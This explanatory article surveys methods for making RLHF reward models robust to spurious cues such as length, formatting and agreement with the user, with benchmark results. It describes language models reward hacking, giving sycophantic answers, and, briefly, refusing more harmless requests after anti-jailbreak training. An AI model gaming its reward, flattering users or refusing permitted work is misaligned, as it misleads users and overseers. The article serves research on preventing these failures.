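A reward model scores answers written by a language model. Developers train it on comparisons in which people read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly. A reward model is therefore a text classifier that predicts which answer people prefer, and like any other classifier, it can learn spurious features. In the training data, people may more often choose answers that are long, are neatly formatted or agree with the user, even when these qualities don't make the answers better.

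If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the usual model assumes that people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). For a winning answer y_w and a losing answer y_l, the pairwise loss is

−ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

This loss is cross-entropy with the difference in scores as the logit. The two answers usually differ in many ways, and the loss does not depend on which difference decided the choice. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if 80% of winning answers are longer, a reward model can be right 80% of the time just by picking the longer answer. In their own data, the winner was longer in about 60% of comparisons.

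A small error in a reward model can do more damage than the same error in an ordinary classifier, because training a language model against it amounts to searching for such errors. Suppose a reward model gives 3 points for a correct answer and 0.5 points for every 100 words. When two answers differ by 50 words, length changes the gap between their scores by only 0.25 points and rarely decides which one scores higher. But a language model can gain 3 points by adding 600 words, as much as it would gain by correcting a wrong answer. Raising the score without improving the answer is called reward hacking.

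### Ties for style and losses for substance

An answer changed only in style is a confounder counterfactual and should keep its score. Developers could penalise the difference in scores, as Garg and colleagues did with logits, or they could label the pair a tie. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

−½ [ln σ(Δ) + ln σ(−Δ)]

The loss for a pair labeled as a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. An answer made worse in substance, for example by adding a factual error, is a label counterfactual. It needs no new loss, because the original becomes the preferred answer, y_w, and the edited copy becomes the rejected answer, y_l.

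Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use both losses in a method called Crome. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the qualities that matter in an answer, such as accuracy and relevance, then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of these qualities. Crome creates ties by pairing two answers with an unrelated question. Since neither answers that question, the reward model should prefer neither, whatever their style, so nobody has to list the spurious features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) instead targets specific known biases with its edits, partly because Joshi and He had found that untargeted edits can lack variety.

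RRM builds new comparisons from existing answers instead of editing texts. For each prompt, it takes the two original answers and four answers to two other prompts. It labels each original answer as better than each of the other four, which gives eight new comparisons, and labels every pair among those four as a tie, which gives six more. In the eight comparisons with a winner, answers that won and answers that lost in the original data appear equally often on each side, so length and format no longer predict the result.

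This dilutes the original correlation but does not remove it. If developers used every pair, one in nine of the comparisons with a winner would be an original, so the average association between style and winning would be a ninth as strong. A reward model could also learn to check whether each answer is on topic, and to prefer the longer one when both are on topic. Only the original comparisons contain two on-topic answers, and length still predicts the winner in them. Crome is less prone to this problem because its edited answers stay on topic.

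Srivastava and colleagues compared the methods on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one is known to be better. The table gives accuracy in per cent for reward models based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2:

| Training | Average | Ordinary chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons only | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| With RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
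| With Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Crome's advantage over RRM is almost entirely in safety and reasoning, where Gemini's own knowledge would help most. The comparison had no baseline trained on extra pairs that Gemini had only ranked, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the edits. When a weaker model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote the edits, Crome averaged 85.2%, still ahead of RRM's 82.5%.

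*reWordBench* (2025) found that leading reward models became less accurate after small changes to the text that preserved its meaning or the correct ranking. Crome also beat the other two methods on 21 of 23 such changes, although it had not been trained on them.

Style edits can also help decide which human comparisons to trust. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses simple rules to remove formatting, wordiness or stock phrases from the winning answer. If the edit changes the winner's lead by 0.4 without reversing the result, the comparison gets a weight of 0.6 instead of 1 in the training loss. The method does not train on the edited answers. On the hard part of the benchmark RM-Bench, where style favours the worse answer, it raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0%. Guessing would also score 50%, so style no longer misled the model, but it had not learned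 to pick the better answer. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 49.8% to 54.4%.

*HARVE* (2026) edits a reward model without retraining it. It compares good answers with matched versions that exploit the reward model, finds the directions in which the model's internal representations of the two differ, and removes those directions from the layer that computes the score. Its test set has 1,203 such pairs, covering 13 kinds of exploitation.

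### Penalties without edited answers

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, argue that length counterfactuals are too hard to write, since it is unclear what an answer of length 100 would have been at length 50. They use the MMD penalty instead. They sort answers into bins by length and add to the pairwise loss

λ · Σ MMD(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′)

where the sum runs over pairs of bins. The penalty again has an unconditional version and a conditional one, which here treats winning and losing answers separately.

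They measured the effect on language models trained against the reward model. In one experiment, they added the phrase "Yes, you are right" to 80% of winning answers and 20% of losing ones. After reinforcement learning, they sampled 50 answers to each test prompt and counted the prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase. This was true of 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

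That measure may understate the remaining problem. A model that used the phrase in 97% of its answers, independently each time, would use it in all 50 answers for only about 22% of prompts. The user's suggested answer was also always correct in this experiment, so agreeing was not a mistake. The result is therefore more about a stock phrase than about sycophancy, the tendency to endorse false beliefs.

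The two versions of the penalty had different drawbacks when Wang and colleagues turned sentiment classification into a preference task. On Yelp reviews that mentioned prices, the conditional penalty raised accuracy from 71.5% to 99.0% and almost eliminated the bias towards one label. On IMDb reviews that mentioned music, it reduced the bias but lowered accuracy from 74.0% to 55.7%, not far above guessing. The unconditional penalty raised accuracy on those IMDb reviews to 88.4% but left most of the bias.

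*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the internal representation of an answer into two parts and computes the score from only one, without specifying which features are spurious. A second network is trained to predict human preferences from the unused part, while the representation is trained to make those predictions fail. The theory behind this is doubtful because length predicts preferences in the training data, so the method should remove information about length from the unused part and possibly move it into the part that determines the score. A separate penalty limits how much information the scoring part can hold, but it does not target length specifically.

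The method still worked well in their tests. Average scores varied less across lengths under this method (standard deviation 0.03) than under the MMD penalty (0.09). When they added a stock opening phrase mostly to winning answers, the method was 70.6% accurate on test pairs that sometimes contained the phrase, compared with 67.1% for the MMD penalty and 59.2% for ordinary training.

### Benchmark accuracy and the behaviour of trained models

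These methods differ in whether they use edited texts and in how researchers tested them:

| Method | What it uses | Where researchers measured gains |
|---|---|---|
| Crome, by Srivastava and colleagues | Answers edited in substance, and ties from unrelated questions | Benchmarks and selection among several answers |
| RRM, by Liu and colleagues | Unedited answers paired with other prompts | Benchmarks, selection and a trained language model |
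| DynaCF | Answers edited in style, used only to set weights | Benchmarks |
| MMD penalty, by Wang and colleagues | Distributions of scores | Trained language models |
| Split representation, by Yang and colleagues | Neither edited texts nor a list of spurious features | Benchmarks and trained language models |

A reward model's benchmark accuracy can be a poor guide to how well it works in training. Yang and colleagues compared their method with InfoRM, an earlier reward model designed to filter out irrelevant information. On mathematics problems from new sources, InfoRM picked the better of two solutions 82.5% of the time, almost the same as an ordinary reward model's 83.0%. But a language model that solved 80.0% of the problems before reinforcement learning solved only 49.9% after training against InfoRM, compared with 83.1% after training against the ordinary reward model and 89.6% with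 the split representation.

An intermediate test of a reward model is to have it pick one of N answers written by a language model. The reward model's errors affect the choice, but the language model does not learn to exploit them. With 32 answers per prompt, GPT-4 judged Crome's choice better than an ordinary reward model's in 44.8% of cases and worse in 21.9%, with the rest tied.

Liu and colleagues also trained language models. A Gemma model wrote five answers to each prompt, and the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a training pair. RRM raised the win rate against GPT-4's answers from 33.5% to 52.5% with a correction for length, but only from 41.1% to 43.3% without it. Average length fell from 2,416 to 1,723 characters, so much of the benefit was similar quality in fewer words. When the ties were left out, the corrected win rate was still 51.7%. A method designed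 only to remove length bias reached 48.3%.

Other work also reports better behaviour after training. *reWordBench* found that penalising inconsistent scores led to answers that automatic judges rated higher. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) added examples designed to fool the reward model and reports less reward hacking in the language models trained against it. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026), which rewards answers for matching the prompt's intention, instead reports a 3.6% gain on RewardBench for a 9-billion-parameter model.

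### Irrelevant cues in the prompt

Irrelevant cues, such as the user's race or opinion, can also appear in the prompt. Comparing scores across prompts is then a problem, because the pairwise loss only compares answers to the same prompt. Adding 1 point to the score of every answer to one prompt would leave the training loss unchanged, but a penalty that compared scores across two prompts would count the extra point as bias. Demir and colleagues therefore swapped the demographic words in the answers and scored both sets under the same prompt.

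They also found that the reward model itself tended to score identical answers higher when the prompt described a white or male person. Ordinary reinforcement learning against this reward model made the language model more helpful but increased the differences between its answers for different groups.

Consistency training applies the same idea directly to the language model, without a reward model. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) pairs multiple-choice questions with copies in which the user favours a wrong answer. In the simpler method, the model answers the original question, then learns to give the same response to the copy. The original response is a fixed target, so it does not move towards the sycophantic one, as it could under a penalty on the difference between two logits.

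A second method matches the model's internal activations instead of its words. If h(p) is the activation at a given layer and position for prompt p, the loss is the average of

‖h(prompt with opinion) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

where h₀ comes from the model before this training. The average covers only the text at the end that both prompts share, since training on every position made the model behave erratically.

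Irpan and colleagues tested both methods on questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The table gives results in per cent:

| Model | Training | Resisted the user's wrong answer | Accuracy on clean questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 67.8 | 81.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Matching responses | 79.5 | 82.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Matching activations | 80.1 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 86.0 | 90.3 |
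| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Matching responses | 89.2 | 89.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Matching activations | 86.7 | 87.8 |

When Gemini learned from responses by the older GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of its own, its accuracy on clean questions fell to 66.4%. But training a model on its own responses can only extend good behaviour it already has, and if its response to a clean question is wrong, it learns to repeat the error.

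Because the user favoured a wrong answer in every training pair, a model could also do well by learning to avoid whatever the user suggests. The sycophancy test used only wrong suggestions, so it could not distinguish this habit from ignoring the user's opinion. A test with correct suggestions could tell the two apart.

Training a model to ignore a cue can affect other behaviour. When Irpan and colleagues used matching responses to stop Gemini from obeying disguised harmful requests, the success rate of one set of attacks fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. However, on one test, the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that Gemini answered also fell, from 98.1% to 73.1%. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of such requests to the training data would reduce this drop.

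### When style carries substance

Many style changes also change the substance. Shortening a proof may remove a step, and removing the numbers from a recipe may make it harder to follow. Labelling the two versions a tie then creates an asymmetric counterfactual. Even the rules in DynaCF, which check that numbers in mathematical answers are kept, may remove useful content.

Srivastava and colleagues tried several ways of making ties. One was to paraphrase an answer, but they warn that a paraphrase can accidentally alter the content. Another was to rewrite the losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping its own style. A third was to pair both answers with an unrelated question. Rewriting the losing answer did best on reworded texts, and using unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. An unrelated question avoids asymmetric pairs because the substance of both answers is irrelevant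 to it. The original comparisons can also still train the reward model to score a style higher where it suits the prompt, such as numbered steps in a recipe.

A distributional penalty avoids faulty edits, but it can still penalise an accurate reward model. If long answers really are complete more often than short ones, the unconditional penalty penalises the model for correctly scoring them higher on average, just as it would penalise a perfect classifier for labelling fewer horror reviews than romance reviews positive.

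Agreement with the user raises the same difficulty, since agreeing is right when the user is right. Irpan and colleagues give the example of a statement that a maths expert usually picks a certain answer. A model should ignore this cue when asked for 2 + 2, but when it cannot solve the question, the expert's opinion is evidence. Whether a cue is spurious can therefore depend on the question.

Someone has to judge, for each kind of prompt, whether demographic details should change the answer. Demir and colleagues wrote a labelling policy with domain experts for making this decision, and they acknowledge that its labels rest on contestable value judgements. They plan to release their pairs of prompts but not their scoring rubrics, to avoid presenting those judgements as ground truth.
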